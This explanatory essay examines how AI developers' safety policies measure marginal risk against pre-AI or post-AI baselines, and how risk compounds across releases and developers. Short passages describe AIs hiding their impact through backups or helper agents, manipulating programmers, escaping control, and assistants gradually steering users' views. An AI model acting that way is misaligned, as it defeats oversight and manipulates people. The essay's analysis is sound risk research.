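In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Chen and Alaga (2025) reviewed developers' safety policies and distinguished two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models that people can already use. Chen and Alaga found that developers did not consistently specify which one they meant. They warned that with post-AI baselines, each model may appear safe while the combined risk from all of them becomes unacceptable.

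If a new model would help an attacker exactly as much as a rival's existing model does, its marginal risk is close to zero against a post-AI baseline, though it may be large against a pre-AI baseline.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also raises the question of whether the baseline should include a company's own earlier models. If it does, the company raises the baseline with every release.

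Comparing a release with a pre-AI baseline takes more work than comparing it with models already available. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first uses historical frequencies, case studies and expert advice to estimate the risk without language models, and then estimates how much the models add. This doesn't work as well for the risk of people losing control of an AI, because that risk has no pre-AI level to start from.

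### Twenty releases of 3 percent

Suppose every developer refuses to release a model that raises the risk of some disaster by more than 5 percent. Twenty models that each raise it by 3 percent would all pass. Together they would raise the risk by about 81 percent (1.03^20 ≈ 1.81). The twenty increases add up to 60 percentage points, and compounding accounts for the rest.

| Baseline for the twentieth release | Measured increase | Limit of 5% |
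|---|---|---|
| The world just before it | 3% | passes |
| The world after the same developer's last release, if four developers take turns | 13% | fails |
| The world after the tenth release | 34% | fails |
| The world before the first release | 81% | fails |

Against the world before the first release, the second model would already fail, because the total increase would be 6.09 percent.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms, since a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. An absolute limit also slows the compounding of risk across releases. If the risk starts at 1 percent a year and each model raises it by 3 percent, the first model adds 0.03 percentage points and the nineteenth would add 0.051, which exceeds a limit of 0.05 points per release. But the first eighteen models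 would already have raised the risk by 70 percent, and developers could still release models that each add slightly less than the limit.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily make the overall risk grow exponentially. Its strongest objection is to comparing each open-weight model with the previous one. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the developer can't take it back if the overall risk later turns out to be too high.

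A moving baseline is less dangerous if the permitted increase is zero. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. All twenty models would fail that test. But the principle doesn't limit the number of systems, and two equally safe railways will have more accidents than one.

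### The case for counting existing models

The main argument for a post-AI baseline is that it measures the effect of the release decision. If anyone can already download a model that helps attackers, withholding an equivalent one leaves that help in place and deprives other people of a useful product. After the twenty releases in the example, a twenty-first model that adds no risk would still show an 81 percent increase over the pre-AI baseline. That baseline shows that the total risk is too high, but not whether a particular release increased it.

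Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than absolute risk. Williams and colleagues, who generally consider marginal risk a sensible measure, point out that catastrophes are too rare to support good estimates of absolute risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats heightened marginal risk as one reason to cover a risk in a company's safety framework.

Competition strengthens the argument. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Yet leading companies can hold models back. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up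 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause doesn't remove the risk from existing models, and its effect on total risk depends on what other developers release in the meantime.

The argument works best for deliberate misuse. Even there, according to Williams and colleagues, it holds only if the attacker knows that the other model can help, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both models together. They think the last condition is unlikely because models have different strengths.

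The argument mostly fails for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous health advice, a second chatbot with the same fault exposes more people to it. The risk of losing control also grows with the number of models. If each model independently has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2 percent with two models and about 18 percent with twenty. The risk grows even if no model is more capable than the one before it, so a comparison of capabilities would not show the increase.

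### What the companies' policies allow

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. The table gives the wording they collected for five of the companies. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and still listed the July 2026 version as current on December 2, 2026.

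| Company | Version | What the company may compare a model with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | other developers' systems, taking their risks as unavoidable |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | another developer's highly capable model with weaker safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | publicly available models with weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | a world without this particular model |
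| Microsoft | February 2025 | available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

Amazon's wording leaves open whether "existing tools" include other companies' models. Anthropic uses both kinds of baseline. Its threshold for help with new biological and chemical weapons uses a fixed baseline, a world with only the best models of 2023. But when Anthropic decides whether to proceed despite high industry-wide risk, it may argue that its own systems add relatively little.

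Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. From late 2024, the policy included an exception for cases where a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards. The current policy drops that commitment, but Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors can show strong safety measures that it has not yet matched.

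In other cases the policy relies on disclosure and approval. Every three to six months, Anthropic must report the absolute risk remaining from all its publicly deployed models, even when its marginal contribution is small. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. These rules make one company's total risk easier to see, but they don't set a level at which releases must stop, just as the thresholds in British Columbia only triggered further review.

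*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the London research centre GovAI, says it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't keep. It also raises the concern that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

OpenAI's clause is narrower. If another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. If every company followed that last condition, the least protective company could never relax its safeguards, so standards could not keep falling. A single company without such a rule could still lead the others to weaken their safeguards towards its own level.

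OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, but it still applied the framework's thresholds in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model was the first to reach the critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. This threshold describes what a model can do, so it does not change when other models improve. Once a model reaches the threshold, the marginal clause applies to the safeguards. Constantin reports that one safeguard, OpenAI's new monitoring, adds about 20 percent to the computing power required.

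To use such a clause properly, a company has to judge a competitor's capabilities and safeguards, and the effect of relaxing its own safeguards. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. In 2025 Anthropic couldn't establish whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold, and it knows far less about other companies' models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes more generally that some emerging safety practices may undermine established risk management, which aims to reduce risk to an acceptable level. A limit on each increase in risk doesn't set an acceptable level for the total.

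### Two AIs that would each do the other's work

Even perfect measurements of marginal risk can miss the total. Stuart Armstrong first noticed this problem in impact penalties, and Arbital describes it with two AIs that have the same task. They normally share the work, but if either fails to act, the other does all of it. In the forest example, each AI might clear 50 hectares:

| Who does nothing | Hectares cleared | Difference from what happens |
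|---|---|---|
| Neither AI | 100 | – |
| The first AI | 100 | 0 |
| The second AI | 100 | 0 |
| Both AIs | 0 | 100 |

Together, the two AIs have cleared 100 hectares of forest, but each correctly reports that it has no impact, because the forest would be gone without it too. An impact budget for each AI doesn't help, since both running totals stay at zero. An AI could also create this situation by building its own backup, as with the helper agents that hide their maker's impact.

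*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count their competitors' expected systems when judging how much risk their own model adds, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Meta's definition of a critical model has the same weakness, because it covers a model only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Neither of two equally dangerous models meets the definition if different companies release them at the same time, but if one comes out months earlier, the definition should still cover it.

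The overlap can be partial. A comment on the forum post *marginal risk is bs* imagines several developers trying to build superintelligent AI. Its invented figures are consistent with each developer having an 80 percent chance of success, and with a 90 percent chance of catastrophe if at least one succeeds.

| Developers | Chance that someone succeeds | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
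|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

With three developers, each can truthfully say that dropping out would lower the risk by only 2.88 points. These three reductions add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the 89.28 points by which the risk would fall if all three stopped together. The commenter accepts that a marginal calculation ignores the possibility that developers coordinate. The marginal figure is relevant to a developer deciding alone, but a regulator who can stop all three needs the larger number.

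Courts have dealt with similar cases. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause disease. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some jurisdictions would hold every mine liable, although precautions at any single mine would not have prevented the illness.

Joint accounting means deciding whose actions to count together, then comparing the actual world with one in which none of those actions happened. For the two AIs, the joint impact is 100 hectares cleared. A standard way to divide the total is to average each participant's contribution over every order in which they could have joined. This assigns 50 hectares to each AI and just under 30 points of risk to each of the three developers. A limit doesn't require this division as long as someone measures the whole cleared area.

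This is much harder with AI models than with trees, because nobody can measure the total risk directly. An authority would need information about every developer's models and safeguards, and the power to delay a release that looks harmless by itself. Anthropic's policy suggests that outside bodies should govern all relevant developers and judge their safety arguments. Chen and Alaga ask for less, recommending that developers state their baseline, disclose more about risk factors, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

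Making one AI responsible for a longer series of effects has its own dangers. Arbital notes that an AI that minimises its impact across several tasks might try to control the weather so that its later actions disturb the weather less. It might also manipulate its programmers into choosing tasks with less impact.

### Harm that builds up through use

A limit on new releases would not prevent harm that builds up as people use existing models. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by an uncontrollable AI, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken political and economic institutions until some shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover. Kasirzadeh gives a philosophical argument that the accumulative path is possible, but doesn't establish how likely it is.

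Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) apply the idea to everyday conversations in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. They imagine someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Every answer is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer who checks one answer at a time would find nothing wrong. But over many sessions, the assistant may learn which explanations the person accepts and make other views harder to consider. Li and colleagues call underestimating such harms "trajectory neglect".

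Some of the evidence comes from studies of social media. In one, people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage became more likely to express it again. In another, the link between social media use and momentary well-being was positive for some adolescents, negative for others, and weak or absent for the rest, so an average could hide harm to some of them.

There is less evidence on AI, and the findings are mixed. A three-week study found that repeated interaction with excessively agreeable AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real social interactions. A four-week randomised trial assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use and found that the assignment had no significant effects. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling. Other studies have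 found that AI companions temporarily reduce loneliness.

None of these studies lasted long enough to test for harm that builds over years. Li and colleagues present social media as a guide to what researchers should investigate and acknowledge that no study they cite demonstrates the full chain from flattery to disclosure to manipulation. That caution seems right to me. Repetition can also help people learn, and a change in someone's views is not in itself a harm.

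Li and colleagues recommend measuring people before they start using a system and following them over time. Without that early measurement, researchers could end up with a shifting baseline, as happened in fisheries science. Because a record of someone's conversations with an assistant is far more sensitive than data on fish or cleared land, they also want consent, limited storage and secure access. A system that collects everything to detect gradual harm could itself cause a gradual loss of privacy.
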